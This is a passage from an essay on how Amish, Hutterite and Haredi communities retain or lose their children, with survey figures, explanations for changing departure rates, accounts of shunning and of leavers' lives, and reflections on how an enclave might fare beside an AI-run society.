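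Ministers' families provide some evidence against sorting. A congregation nominates men who live up to Amish values and then chooses among them by lot. If devout parents were the main reason strict groups keep their children, ministers' children should be clearly more likely to stay. In Geauga, 19 percent of ministers' families had at least one child who left, compared with 23 percent of other families, a difference that could easily be chance. The test is weak because ministers have slightly larger families, and so more children who might leave. To separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the parents, researchers would need records of children whose parents changed affiliation while the children were young.

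### Why fewer young people left

Amish retention rose as contact with modern life increased, though such contact might be expected to draw the young away. Greksa and Korbin suggest that American society changed so much faster than the Amish that the two grew further apart. In their account, the buggy and plain dress became stronger marks of identity, and young people who met outsiders at work could see more clearly what they would be choosing. Hickey takes a similar view. As jobs came to require more schooling, Amish people with an eighth-grade education became less able to manage outside the community, and changes in sexual morality, divorce and drug use made the outside look worse to them.

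This fits the differences between affiliations, but it doesn't fit the timing well. Cars and electricity already set the Amish apart when people born in the 1920s came of age, yet more than a fifth of that group in Lancaster left. Perhaps how much the Amish differed from the nearest similar church mattered more than how much they differed from American society. Early in the century, the difference between the churches was small. Old Order Amish still had substantial contact with Mennonites, and some congregations ran Sunday schools like theirs, according to Nolt (2001). From 1927, people who wanted to remain plain with fewer restrictions could also join the Beachy Amish, a new church that kept plain dress but soon adopted cars and electricity, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*.

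An AI society would mostly remove the practical barrier that Hickey describes, because people who left would get a home and an income whatever their schooling. Moral objections to life outside, the other part of the explanation, could remain or grow.

The second explanation is work. As the Amish multiplied, farmland near their large settlements became scarce and expensive. All but one of the fathers Ericksen and colleagues interviewed in Lancaster named the cost or scarcity of land as the main problem for a young man who wanted to farm. Of the sons who married in 1962, 69 percent were running a farm before they turned 26, compared with 49 percent of those who married in 1972. Leaving also became more common. Among the siblings of the couples who married in 1962, 7 percent were no longer Old Order Amish, compared with 17 percent of the siblings of the 1972 couples, even though the latter had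 probably had less time to leave.

Ericksen and colleagues feared that more would leave as land ran out. In Geauga, many Amish stayed by taking wage work, which requires less land. A farm takes 40 to 60 acres, while a wage worker needs only two to four acres to graze the family's horses. The church had once treated factory work as grounds for excommunication but later accepted it. Between 1973 and 1993, the share of household heads who farmed fell from 31 to 17 percent, though the number of farmers hardly changed. Most other household heads worked in factories, lumber yards or construction. Very few people left the church as farming declined, so wage work does not necessarily draw children away.

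Studies of fathers' occupations disagree on whether farming helps keep children Amish. In Lancaster, 98 percent of the 108 grown children of farmers were still Amish, compared with 87 percent of the 270 children of other men. But only 18 of the fathers were still farming, and many of the others had retired from it. Three families without a farming father had lost 15 of their 21 children. Excluding those families, about 92 percent of the non-farmers' children had stayed. In Elkhart-LaGrange, Meyers found only a small and statistically insignificant advantage for farmers.

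The pattern in Geauga seems to be the opposite of Lancaster's. About 13 percent of factory and lumber workers' families and 12 percent of construction workers' families had at least one child leave, compared with 15 percent of farmers' families. Among families where the father had an unusual or vaguely described job, 42 percent did, and Greksa and Korbin wonder whether these men were less inclined to conform. The fathers' ages may be a simpler explanation for these differences. Fewer than a third of the factory, lumber and construction workers in the directory had any grown children, compared with about half of the farmers and three quarters of the men with unusual jobs. The wage workers were therefore mostly younger, and those with grown children probably had fewer of them, so fewer could have left. The study does not adjust for this, so its figures are weak evidence that a father's wage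 job makes his children more likely to stay.

The two settlements are easier to reconcile if young men tend to stay when they can earn a living in a way their church respects. In Lancaster in the 1970s that mostly meant farming, and many fathers could not provide a farm. In Geauga no occupation had higher standing than another, as long as it supported a family. Meyers suggests that the Amish regard wage work as a means to an end and get their identity from religion and community. This explanation is the best supported, but it rests on comparing settlements that also differ in other ways.

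This explanation should also worry an enclave most, because the jobs that let Geauga's young people stay came largely from the outside economy, which paid for human labour. Holmes mentions that manual labour may lose value in a more robotic world. Beside an AI society, factories would have little reason to hire people from an enclave, and outside customers might have little reason to buy what its workshops made. The enclave would then need enough land for every new household, or another source of income that did not depend on competing with machines.

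The third explanation is separate schools. The Amish had usually sent their children to small rural public schools. Johnson-Weiner explains that they began to open their own when the authorities merged those schools and raised the leaving age. The first opened in Delaware in 1925. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* that Amish parents could end their children's schooling after the eighth grade.

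The ruling came too late to have started the rise in retention. People in the Geauga cohort born between 1938 and 1947 left much less often than those in the cohort before it, and they had all turned 14 by 1961. The spread of Amish schools could have contributed earlier, but the settlement studies do not compare children by the kind of school they attended.

Wang (2015) uses an economic model of Amish schooling to predict that the ruling would make more people leave. While the state enforced high school attendance, a young person could get more schooling and still join the church. Once the Amish could enforce their own ban on high school, those with the most to gain from education would have to give it up or leave. Census data show that former Amish do have more schooling and higher earnings than the Amish, but they could have gained both after leaving. The Geauga directory shows no jump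 in departures, and the cohort born between 1958 and 1967, who turned 14 between 1972 and 1981, had the lowest losses. The ruling could still have had a national effect, since one settlement may not be typical.

Hickey points out that a proper test would need a group of Amish people who had finished high school, and no such group exists. A smaller comparison may be possible in Holmes County, where some Amish parents still choose public schools because they think the teaching is better. Peaceful Societies reports that many of these parents also own shares in the local Amish school so that they can move their children at any time. But parents who choose public schools probably differ from their neighbours in other ways.

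### When whole congregations change

Retention figures measure departures by individuals, but the largest change in Amish membership came when congregations changed affiliation. In the nineteenth century the Amish gradually divided into the Old Order, who kept to the older ways, and the Amish Mennonites, who were more open to change. Most of the Amish Mennonites later merged with the Mennonites, as Nolt describes. Someone could therefore have become a Mennonite without ever leaving the congregation they were born into.

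The studies above therefore measure how well the Old Order, the side that refused to change, has kept its children since the division. They leave out the Amish whose congregations gave up the separate way of life together. Similarly, most of the Hutterite immigrants to North America took up private farms.

The Quakers relaxed their rules further. In the nineteenth century they too had plain dress, distinctive speech and a strict code, and many of their young people left or lost their membership for breaking it. Hickey writes that some Quaker communities relaxed the code to keep members, while others refused and died out. Even the conservative communities that survived eventually allowed marriage with outsiders. An enclave beside an AI society could similarly accept one technology after another to keep its children. Its retention rate might stay excellent, but its members would end up living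 much like everyone else.

### The Hutterites

The best-known Hutterite retention figure, 98 percent into the 1970s, is higher than almost any Amish figure. The sociologist John Hostetler documented it, Nolt told Anabaptist World. Ericksen and colleagues, including Hostetler, offer an explanation that fits the evidence on Amish work. An Amish family has to provide its own children with a livelihood, and when families fail to do this, their children often leave. A Hutterite colony feeds, clothes and employs everyone, so no young man has to leave because his father has no land to give him.

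The sources that describe the Hutterite population have no cohort table like the one for Geauga, and the research on those who left is too old to give a current rate. Mackie (1965) presented *The Defector from the Hutterite colony*, a master's thesis, as a pilot study. Peter, Boldt and colleagues (1982) devoted *The dynamics of religious defection among Hutterites* to departures, soon after the period of Hostetler's 98 percent figure. Three of the co-authors also contributed to Karl Peter's book on Hutterite society, which Manitoba History's *Karl A. Peter, The Dynamics of Hutterite Society* calls an important source on a little-understood minority.

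More recent accounts agree that Hutterite retention has fallen since the 1970s, but not on how far. In a 2010 book cited by Anabaptist World, Rod Janzen and Max Stanton attributed the fall in Hutterite births, from more than ten per woman in the mid-20th century to 4.8 by 1990, to higher defection, later marriage and smaller families. Nolt believes that retention is lower than it was, but similar to other plain groups' and no longer falling.

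Population growth offers a rough check on how many children stay. The Hutterites had 483 colonies in 2009, or between 47,092 and 55,352 people at typical colony sizes. By 2024 there were 58,392 Hutterites. At that rate, their population would grow by 11 to 54 percent in a 30-year generation. The Amish population grows by about 160 percent in a generation.

If Hutterite women still had 4.8 children each, growth that slow would mean that only about 46 to 64 percent of the children stayed. If retention is instead near 85 percent, as Nolt's comparison with other plain groups implies, women must now be having only about 2.6 to 3.6 children each. The second is more likely because Nolt also says that Hutterite families have become smaller, and suggests that this may be partly because standard colony housing leaves little room to add on. In that case, the share of Hutterite children who must stay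 to keep the population from shrinking has risen to between 55 and 76 percent, far above the share the Amish need.

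## How many Haredi children stay

About 87 percent of Israelis who grew up Haredi still call themselves Haredi as adults, close to the Amish rate of 85 percent. The Haredi rate is harder to establish because there are no baptisms or family directories to count from. General surveys are usually too small to help. Pew Research Center's *4 facts about religious switching within Judaism in Israel*, for example, drew on interviews with 591 Jewish adults in 2024, too few of whom had grown up Haredi to give a retention rate.

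### Tracing people through their schools

Regev and Gordon (2021), in *Trends in Joining and Leaving the Ultra-Orthodox Sector*, used school records to work out who had a Haredi upbringing. They started with a list of high schools that were certainly Haredi, mostly ones under Haredi supervision that entered no pupils for the national matriculation exams. They added a doubtful school if more than 75 percent of its pupils' brothers had gone to schools already on the list, and repeated this check until they had classified every school. A household counted as Haredi if more than half of its children went to listed schools. Regev and Gordon then matched people from these households to government labour force surveys, in which adults describe their own religiosity.

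In 2017, 13.3 percent of people aged 20 to 64 with a Haredi upbringing, about 53,400 people, did not describe themselves as Haredi. Because people can stop calling themselves Haredi without changing how they live, Regev and Gordon also looked at where parents sent their children to school. When the parents had attended Haredi high schools, a similar share of the children, 14.3 percent, went to a non-Haredi high school. Like the Amish directories, the main measure, self-description, misses children whose parents left and took them along.

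An older estimate, which compared the number of pupils in the first and eighth grades of Haredi schools, put the net loss between birth and the early twenties at 15 percent. Regev and Gordon object that many non-Haredi religious families use Haredi primary schools and then move their children elsewhere. Weinreb (2025), who co-wrote the estimate, says in *Israel 2025* that it needs updating.

The share of people who leave differs greatly between the streams of Haredi society. Among Hasidim, whose communities each follow their own rebbe, or spiritual leader, 5.4 percent had left. Among Lithuanians, who put the most emphasis on Torah study, 8.6 percent had left, and among Sephardim, whose families came from North Africa and the Middle East, 26.4 percent had. Sephardim who had studied in Lithuanian schools were in between, at 17 percent, and so was Chabad, a Hasidic movement that Regev and Gordon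 counted separately. Loss rates differ even more between Amish affiliations, but much of the Haredi difference has a cause that hardly exists among the Amish.

### Children of the newly religious

By 2017, about 59,500 people aged 20 to 64 had become Haredi after growing up in less strict religious or secular Jewish homes, slightly more than had left the Haredi community. Only 1.8 percent of Jews from such homes become Haredi, but so many Jews grow up in them that those who join make up about 15 percent of Haredi adults.

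Children of converts to Haredi life leave much more often than other Haredi children. Regev and Gordon studied people aged 19 to 25 who had attended Haredi high schools. Of those whose parents had also attended one, 5.5 percent no longer called themselves Haredi, compared with 30.7 percent of those whose parents had not, usually because the parents became Haredi later. The study's figures imply that people whose parents had not attended a Haredi high school made up about a sixth of the sample but just over half of those who had left.

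The 5.5 percent figure is too low for established families, because it omits people who left before high school or will leave after 25. Among all young people whose parents attended Haredi high schools, 13.7 percent were not Haredi. That is probably too high, because some of the parents had left before their children were born. The rate for established families is probably between the two. Converts do not explain all of the Sephardi losses. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Transitions Between Religious Groups among Israeli Jews*, an English summary of the study, puts the share who leave at about 20 percent even in established Sephardi families.

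The founders of an enclave would all be converts of a kind, so the 31 percent loss may be a better guide to its first generation than the 13 percent average. If the founders had three children per woman and 31 percent of those children left, the founders would barely replace themselves.

Some of the reasons converts' children leave might not apply in a new enclave. Many converts stayed in mixed cities such as Rehovot and Ashkelon instead of moving to Haredi ones, and Regev and Gordon think this made their children more likely to leave. Established Haredim can also be ambivalent about converts for many years, but a new enclave would have no established families. Its founders would still have parents, siblings and old friends outside, though, and their children would know about them.

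### Why losses fell and then rose

A second study comes from Out for Change, an Israeli organisation that helps people who leave Haredi society. According to Tercatin, in *Study finds growing numbers leaving Haredi community, but many staying religious*, its main source was a government social survey that asks people how religious they are now and how religious their household was when they were 15. The table sets its results beside the nearest cohorts in the earlier study:

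| Born | Left, Out for Change | Left, Regev and Gordon |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | about 13% | about 18% (born 1953–1962) |
| 1962–1981 | about 7.5% | under 9% at the lowest |
| 1982–1986 | 8.9% | 10.3% (born 1983–1987) |
| 1987–1991 | 10.3% | 12.0% (born 1988–1992) |
| 1992–1996 | 11.3% | 12.8% (born 1993–1997) |
| 1997–2001 | 12.5% | – |

Both studies show losses falling and then rising, but the school-based figures are higher throughout, most likely because some families use Haredi schools without calling themselves Haredi. If their children grow up to call themselves "very religious", the school method counts them as having left, while the social survey does not count them as ever having been Haredi. The gap is widest for the oldest cohort. Regev and Gordon's classification covers people who headed a Haredi household as well as those who grew up in one, so it may include some older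 people only because of where their children went to school.

The rise is probably real, and the table may understate it, since older people have had more years to leave. Most people who leave do so by 25, according to Adar Anisman, who heads research at Out for Change, but Regev and Gordon find that some leave as late as about 30. The youngest cohort was still in its twenties when surveyed, so a few more of its members will probably leave.

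Anisman attributes the earlier fall to Haredi society closing itself off starting in the 1970s, which made leaving harder. She told Tercatin that it had been fairly open in Israel's first decades and that many people left then. The timing fits, since people born between 1957 and 1961 were reaching adulthood as the change began. Younger Haredi men would also have been less prepared for life outside, since Regev and Gordon found that they were generally less likely than older ones to have a matriculation certificate or a degree. But neither study directly measured how closed Haredi society was, and a gradual change does not easily explain why losses nearly halved from one cohort to the next.

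Regev and Gordon give more weight to money and politics. They describe the 1990s and early 2000s as a golden age for Israeli Haredim, especially Sephardim. Shas, the Sephardi Haredi party, grew quickly, and the government paid generous allowances and began to fund Sephardi institutions on the same terms as others. People in their twenties during those years were the least likely to leave and the most likely to join. In 2003 the government cut the allowances sharply, and losses began to rise with people who were then about 17 to 21.

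Two other findings don't fit the subsidy explanation. In the Out for Change figures, losses had already fallen to about 7.5 percent among people born in the early 1960s, who spent most of their twenties before the golden age. The cuts should also have hurt the Lithuanian stream as much as any, since so many of its men study instead of working, but its losses hardly changed, going from 8.3 percent among people born in 1983–1987 to 7.8 percent among those born in 1993–1997. Between the same cohorts, Sephardi losses rose from 22.4 to 26.7 percent and Hasidic losses from 3.5 to 5.0 percent.

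State support for religious study has since recovered. Cahaner and Malach report that the number of men studying full time in religious academies rose by 83 percent between 2013 and 2023, probably because the state paid them more. Yet the cohort born between 1997 and 2001, which came of age in these years, has the highest losses since the one born around 1960. If subsidies kept people Haredi, its losses should have fallen.

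The golden age may have raised later losses in a different way. People who joined in the 1990s had children who grew up in the 2000s and 2010s, and converts' children often leave. Regev and Gordon call such families "Haredi for one generation". This would explain why losses rose by the most percentage points among Sephardim, who made up well over half of the converts. It does not explain the rise among Hasidim, which was proportionally larger.

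Work and higher education may also have led more young Haredim to leave after 2003 by bringing them into closer contact with other Israelis, as Regev and Gordon suggest. About a third of Haredi men had jobs in 2002 and about half by 2015, according to Cahaner and Malach, while women's employment rose from just over half to 81 percent. The number of Haredim in higher education quadrupled between 2010 and 2025.

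But losses rose faster among young men than among young women, and men made up 58 percent of those who had left by ages 19 to 25. If jobs and colleges drew people away, losses should have risen most among women, whose employment rose most, and levelled off among men, whose employment has barely changed since 2015. This evidence is not decisive, because women may leave later or hide it for longer, but it agrees with the evidence from Geauga County, where the Amish took factory jobs and few of them left the community.

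### Soldiers who had already left

Army records show that many soldiers from Haredi schools are no longer Haredi. Out for Change surveyed 663 men who had served and found that most had left or begun to leave before they enlisted, The Jerusalem Post reports. In the army's general units, 75 percent had left at least a year earlier and another 12 percent left in the year they joined. In units designed for Haredim, half had left at least a year earlier and 21 percent were in the process of leaving. These figures cast doubt on the belief of many Haredi leaders, who oppose military service because they think it makes young men secular.

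About 60 percent of the men who leave Haredi society serve in the army, compared with 8 percent of those who stay. So for most of the men who left, the army was a way into Israeli society after they had decided to leave. The survey can't show what would happen if the army drafted the young men who now avoid it. Nearly 30 percent of the men in Haredi units had not begun to leave when they enlisted, and their experience is a better guide to the effect of a general draft.

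An enclave could make the same mistake about why its own members leave. If most of the young people who took jobs in the AI society later left the enclave, the elders might ban outside work, even though many of those workers had decided to leave before they applied.

### Leaving for a milder version of the same life

Most people who leave Haredi society remain observant Jews. In Regev and Gordon's data, 44 percent of them call themselves religious and another 20 percent very religious. Out for Change found that 46 percent were religious, 20 percent were traditional-religious, and 18 percent had become secular.

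How many people have left therefore depends on how far they have to go before they count:

| Who counts as having left | Share of those raised Haredi |
|---|---|
| Everyone who no longer says "Haredi" | 13.3% |
| The same, without the "very religious" | 10.6% |
| Only those who are no longer religious | 4.8% |

The middle definition may best reflect everyday life, because many of the "very religious" still send their children to Haredi schools and some still live in Haredi neighbourhoods. By the last definition, Haredi society keeps about 95 percent of its children within religious Judaism. But besides religious belief, Haredi society also tries to pass on a separate way of life, with its own schools, neighbourhoods and authorities. Most people who become "religious" give that up, and their children mostly go to non-Haredi schools.

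The milder groups also lose many of their children. Pew Research Center found that only about six in ten Israeli Jews raised "religious", the category next to Haredi, still describe themselves that way. Most of the others have become "traditional", which is milder still. So a man could leave Haredi society for a religious neighbourhood, his daughter could become traditional, and her son could become secular, without any of them making a dramatic break. The survey was small and did not follow the descendants of former Haredim, so nobody knows how common this path is.

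An enclave beside an AI society would probably have similar neighbours. If a village ten miles away kept the same faith and festivals but let an AI doctor treat its sick, a young couple could move there without giving up any of their beliefs. Such moves could end the enclave's way of life even if hardly anyone rejected its religion.

Some people also adopt a less strict way of life but remain Haredi, and they count as retained. The number of primary pupils in state-run Haredi schools, which many parents choose to widen their children's job prospects, rose from 1,322 in 2014 to 23,918 in 2026. That is under 8 percent of Haredi primary pupils, and Regev and Miletzky attribute the growth to economic pressure more than to a change of belief.

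### Fewer births and more departures

Haredi birth rates have fallen while departures have risen. Cahaner and Malach put the total fertility rate at 7.5 in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023. Regev and Miletzky, who identify Haredim differently, put it at 6.2. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* gives 6.1 for 2024, the lowest in 43 years. Regev and Miletzky cite the cost of living and women's more demanding careers as reasons for the decline. Haredim are also marrying later. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds who are married fell from 46 percent in 2014 to about 35 percent in 2024.

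The streams that lose the most children also have the fewest:

| Stream | Children per woman | Share who left | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasidic | 7.0 | 5.4% | 3.3 |
| Lithuanian | 6.6 | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| Sephardi | 5.3 | 26.4% | 2.0 |

The growth factors don't count converts. Three streams are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with the idea that the same outside influences lower both birth rates and retention. If these rates lasted, Sephardim would become a smaller share of Haredim, and the overall rate of leaving would fall even though the rate within each stream stayed the same.

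Weinreb expects a much steeper drop in births. He used the social survey to find how many children women of each age had already had, then assumed that younger women's families would grow in the same proportion as those of slightly older women had. Haredi women aged 25 to 29 had an average of 2.96 children in 2004 and 2.0 in 2024. He forecasts that the 2024 group will have about 4.3 by their early forties, and that women now in their early thirties will have about 5.1.

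The 4.3 is uncertain. It comes from multiplying the 2.0 by a little more than two, and the survey's margin of error of 0.45 either way on the 2.0 would alone allow a final figure from about 3.3 to 5.3. Haredi women may also be postponing children rather than having fewer overall. Weinreb notes that this happened between 2004 and 2014, when women in their late twenties had fewer children but women in their thirties made up the difference. Since 2014, however, Haredi women in their thirties have had fewer children too, and he knows of no society whose birth rate recovered after falling substantially at both ages.

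Researchers have lowered their population projections because of both trends. The accepted forecast, based on official statistics, put Haredim at 32 percent of Israel's population in 2065. Regev and Miletzky now expect about 23 percent if Haredi women keep having an average of 6.2 children, and 18 percent if they average 5 over the coming decades. Part of the difference comes from their lower estimate of the current Haredi population.

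Their growth rates make it possible to separate the effect of departures from that of births. Without any switching in or out, the Haredi population would grow by 3.85 percent a year, from 1.31 million people to about 5.9 million in 40 years. With departures and converts at their present rates, it would grow by 3.45 percent a year to about 5.1 million, a net loss of about 0.8 million, or 14 percent. If fertility then averaged 5.8 instead of 6.2, the total would fall by about another half million. If it averaged 5, the total would fall by 1.3 million instead.

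Departures reduce the future Haredi population by more than the number of people who leave. Regev and Gordon projected that 420,000 people would leave between 2017 and 2067 and 176,000 would join, a net loss of 244,000. Yet their projection for 2067 was 925,000 below the official one, which assumed the same birth rates but no switching. Most of the difference is the children and grandchildren whom the leavers would have had as Haredim. Leavers will still have children elsewhere in Israeli society, but probably fewer.

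The Haredi population almost triples by 2065 even in the lowest of Regev and Miletzky's scenarios. If Haredi women have an average of 4.3 children, as Weinreb forecasts, only 47 percent of those children would need to stay Haredi to keep the population from shrinking.

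## How young people choose, and what leaving costs them

Young Amish people decide as adults whether to join the church, but school, work and courtship have shaped the decision well before then. They leave school after eighth grade, at about 14, and start work soon afterwards. For an undergraduate thesis, *You Can't Change What You Were*, Foster (2016) interviewed 14 people who had left Amish churches in Ohio. One, whom she calls Abram, said his father gave him two free weeks after eighth grade and then sent him to work for a neighbour's roofing company. By 18, a young man like Abram has four years' experience in a trade but no high school diploma.

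Rumspringa begins at about 16, when parents relax their supervision. Unmarried young people usually gather at singings, where they meet at somebody's house, sing hymns and talk, and then pair off for dates. They go to singings until they marry, and the church will not marry anyone who has not joined it. A woman of 20 who doubts the church but wants to marry a man who has no doubts must settle hers, persuade him to leave with her, or give him up. Courtship can also lead people out of the church, as it did for Abram, who joined his Mennonite girlfriend's church.

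Most young Amish people take the vow by 22, so they have at most about four years as legal adults before making a promise they can't break without penalty. They may spend much of that time courting.

### What rumspringa lets them try

Caroline Faulkner, a sociologist who interviews former Amish people, wrote on the Amish America website that even those who leave seldom move suddenly to big cities. Most of her interviewees stayed near home, and some went on living with their parents. Television portrays rumspringa as a time when Amish teenagers run wild in distant cities. *Breaking Amish*, a 2012 series, took its cast to New York. The 2002 documentary *Devil's Playground* followed teenagers who partied and sold drugs, but Foster points out that these were the most extreme cases from one large settlement in Indiana.

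Richard Stevick, who studied Amish adolescents for his book *Growing Up Amish*, also rejects the idea that rumspringa is a time of total freedom. He found that in most communities teenagers neither move away nor hold wild parties. Foster reports Stevick's finding that misbehaviour is more common in larger settlements, and that it matters whether adults or teenagers run the young people's social life.

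For most young Amish people, rumspringa is a trial of Amish social life under looser rules. They don't rent a flat in town, study with outsiders or find out whether they could live among them. Some learn more about outside life through work. Greksa and Korbin note that both young men and young women often work among outsiders while they are deciding whether to join the church.

Some writers think so many stay because of this freedom. Erraticus' *How to Keep Jews Jewish by Being More Like the Amish* (2016) quotes Tom Shachtman's book *Rumspringa*, which argues that people hold most firmly to a faith they have chosen after sampling the alternatives. This may be true of those who do sample them, but most Amish youth sample very little. Haredim, who have no rumspringa and take no adult vow, also keep about the same share of their children.

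The sociologist Denise Reiling found that distress during rumspringa can push people toward baptism. She interviewed unbaptised youth, church members and people who had left, and found high levels of anxiety and depression during these years. Many feared being "caught out", which means dying before baptism and going to hell.

Foster expected to hear about the same fear, but nine of her 14 interviewees said they had not believed that leaving would send them to hell. Three had believed it but lost that fear after they left. The two studies are easy to reconcile, because Foster interviewed only people who had left, which excluded anyone too frightened of hell to leave.

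### What shunning involves

Greksa and Korbin write that people who leave before baptism can expect less contact and help from their families and neighbours, even though the church does not punish them. Shunning after baptism cuts people off much more, often completely.

Church members may still talk to a person they shun, but they refuse to eat at the same table and often refuse to do business. Ruth, one of Foster's interviewees, needed work when her husband fell ill, so she arranged to drive Amish workers to their jobs. The arrangement collapsed when one of them found out who she was. Isaac left a strict Andy Weaver church 28 years before Foster met him. On a recent visit, his parents invited him in and cooked him a meal, but he had to eat it at a separate table. He was the eldest child in a very large family and thought his parents had kept him away because they saw him as a threat to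 the younger ones. They became friendlier once all his siblings had married and left home.

Stricter churches shun more of the members who leave. Charles Hurst and David McConnell surveyed 50 people who had left, as part of the same research that produced their retention figures for Ohio. Foster reports that they found Swartzentruber and Andy Weaver churches shun a member who joins any other affiliation, even another Amish one. Old Order and especially New Order churches are more lenient. Two thirds of the 50 said their church enforced shunning completely and consistently, but some bishops ignored what went on inside families.

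Whether people keep their families after leaving does not depend only on whether they had taken the vow. Faulkner has met people who left after baptism without being excommunicated, and others whose churches officially shun them but whose families remain close to them. Nearly all of Foster's interviewees, including the four who had left before baptism, saw little of their families at first. Contact later improved for 12 of the 14. For those from lenient churches, the vow may therefore make less difference to what they lose by leaving than the formal rules suggest.

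Hutterites who leave also lose any claim to property. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give expelled Hutterites a share of their colony's assets. Milwaukee Magazine's *Breaking Away* describes nine Hutterites who left colonies where nobody had a personal bank account. One of them, Jason Waldner, hid a used car in a garage in town, and early one morning in 2006 a brother secretly drove him to it in a colony car. When he went back for another brother's wedding, he learned he was not welcome at the reception.

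### Why people say they left

Twelve of Foster's 14 interviewees said they left mainly because they were frustrated with Amish life. One wanted to live like other Americans, and one gave both reasons. In Hurst and McConnell's larger survey, 67 percent were motivated more by dissatisfaction with Amish culture than by the attractions of life outside.

Many of the complaints were about rules that seemed arbitrary. Wayne and his wife decided to leave after his church, which had let him use a smartphone for work, cracked down on smartphones. Others said that people had invented the rules and that the Bible did not support them. Dan left 15 years after a church split to which he traced his doubts. He was 18 when the church split, and afterward his parents and his best friend's parents pressed the two boys to stop seeing each other.

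Four of the 14 had become born-again Christians while they were still Amish. They believed that faith alone had saved them, whereas their churches taught that nobody can be sure of salvation. The anthropologist Karen Johnson-Weiner told Milwaukee Magazine that this belief makes people more likely to leave. Traditional Hutterites think of the colony as a boat in a wicked sea, where they can hope to be saved only by working together. Someone who already feels saved doesn't need the colony for salvation and will give up less to stay in it.

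Foster probably met more such people than a random sample would contain. She found most of her interviewees through one another. Two of them run a ministry that helps people who leave the Amish, and it had helped at least two of the others. Leavers may also prefer to remember leaving on principle, and few would tell a researcher that they gave up their church to own a car.

Faulkner, who co-wrote *Understanding defection among the former Amish* (2014), pays more attention to the people leavers had met. Her early results suggested that close friendships with non-Amish co-workers mattered more than contact with non-Amish customers. These friends introduced leavers to other ways of thinking and helped them get by after they left. But Faulkner did not plan to interview people who had stayed, and many of them, like Geauga's factory workers, also know outsiders through work. In a later article,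 *Gendered Motivations for Religious Exit among the Former Amish* (2018), she found that men and women had different motives for leaving.

Adar Anisman of Out for Change told Tercatin that, according to earlier research, many former Haredim left because they wanted another lifestyle or a better quality of life, not because they had lost their faith.

Surveys of people who left the Amish are weak evidence that an enclave could keep its children by treating them well, however rich the outside became. Even if those people mostly left because they were unhappy at home, they left for the outside as it is now, where an Amish carpenter usually remains a carpenter. The surveys leave out the contented young woman who would not leave for a car and a telephone, and an AI society could offer her much more.

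### How they fare

Eight of the 14 former Amish in Foster's study had a fairly easy transition to life outside, and none regretted leaving. Most of the men kept the trades they had learned, such as roofing, shoeing horses or making cabinets, so few needed more schooling. Seven had no high school equivalency certificate and did not plan to get one.

The difficulties were often practical. Abram didn't know how to put petrol in his first car until he watched other drivers do it. Dan now had car payments and insurance, and often couldn't afford the outings he wanted to take with his children. The former Hutterites were surprised by how easy it was to open a bank account or get a driving licence once somebody showed them how.

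Losing friends and family was harder. Levi, who had left eight months earlier, called it probably the toughest time of his life and said that without his new faith he might have gone back. Nine of the 14 considered themselves neither Amish nor "English", the Amish word for other Americans.

Other former members are also mostly positive. Peaceful Societies describes a 2006 article by Paul Nisley on people who left the Amish and entered the professions. Many treasured their upbringing, though they would not go back. Mennonite World Review's *Ex-members of ultra-traditional groups share stories* covers a conference for people from strict religious groups, where many felt that staying would have been even worse for them than leaving. But people who left, were miserable and returned do not attend such conferences, and Foster did not interview any.

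Surveys of former Haredim are much larger and less cheerful. Tercatin gives these results from the Out for Change study:

| | Former Haredim | Current Haredim | Non-Haredi Jews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in low-skilled work | 58% | 33% | 35% |
| Satisfied with their finances | 54% | 73% | 65% |

Haredi boys learn little mathematics or English, which puts them at a disadvantage when they look for work outside. Yehuda Moses, who grew up in the Belz Hasidic community, told Tercatin that gaps in his schooling had kept him from earning a degree, and he became a bookkeeper. Former Haredim in their twenties were 12 percentage points less likely than other Israelis their age to be able to cover their monthly expenses. The gap was small among older people, so many leavers may catch up, although those who left decades ago may also have had an easier start.

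Haredim are more satisfied with their finances than other Jews, even though their households earn much less. They may judge their income by what their neighbours have. Those who leave have richer neighbours, and some also lose their parents' financial help because their parents refuse to pay for a life they disapprove of.

Most former Haredim stay in contact with their parents. In a survey of 1,206 of them, Out for Change found that only 10 percent had no contact. Among those who had left within the past two years, 36 percent described the connection as strong and 26 percent as moderate. Among those who had left a decade earlier, the figures were 40 and 28 percent.

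Surveys disagree about how many leavers are lonely. In the government's social survey, 25 percent of former Haredim reported loneliness and 29 percent depression, about the same as other Israelis. In a survey by Out for Change, a charity that helps leavers, the figures were 75 and 66 percent. The charity says its sample may be unrepresentative, and people in difficulty do seem more likely to know of it and to answer its questions. Leah Bloy, who studies Haredi society at the Hebrew University, thinks the government figure may be too low, because in her research Haredim admit fewer difficulties to government interviewers. Both concerns could be right, in which case the true figure is somewhere in between.

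### Whether the choice is free

Philosophers disagree about how much a group must do before its members count as free to leave, and Chandran Kukathas asks for the least. In *Are there any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he starts from a single natural right, everyone's equal right to be free. His later book, which Norton reviews in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021), compares society to a sea and its associations to islands. The members of each island make and enforce their own rules, and anyone who objects can leave. Kukathas thinks this freedom to associate is valuable even to people who don't care about freedom, because it lets them live by their consciences, whether or not they chose their beliefs.

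Kukathas also thinks that a real freedom to leave depends above all on whether the wider society is open to those who want to join it. An AI society that gave every newcomer a home and an income would easily meet this condition.

An Econlib essay (2010) similarly argues that Amish women's situation is objectionable but far from awful. It holds that keeping them by threats of violence would be a terrible crime, but that a woman who marries an Amish man knows what she is getting into, so her consent is meaningful despite her upbringing.

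Okin (2002) argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* that women need more than a formal right to leave. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry early and learn to defer to men, so the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Amish girls finish school at the same age as boys, but they soon marry and have large families, which makes leaving harder. Where Amish women leave less often than men, as in Elkhart-LaGrange, the difference could mean that they are happier with Amish life or that they are less able to leave.

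In *Consenting Adults?*, the political theorist Steven Mazie (2005) doubted that rumspringa gives the Amish a meaningful way out, even though they seem to have an unusually strong claim to be a voluntary group, since every member of the church had to ask to join. According to Foster's summary, Mazie argued that rumspringa gives young people a materialistic picture of outside life and no experience of other religions or cultures, and that the consequences of leaving, such as losing one's family and fearing hell, are too severe. Mazie relied on the teenagers in *Devil's Playground*, who had seen far more of the outside than most, so his objection about experience is even stronger for ordinary Amish teenagers.

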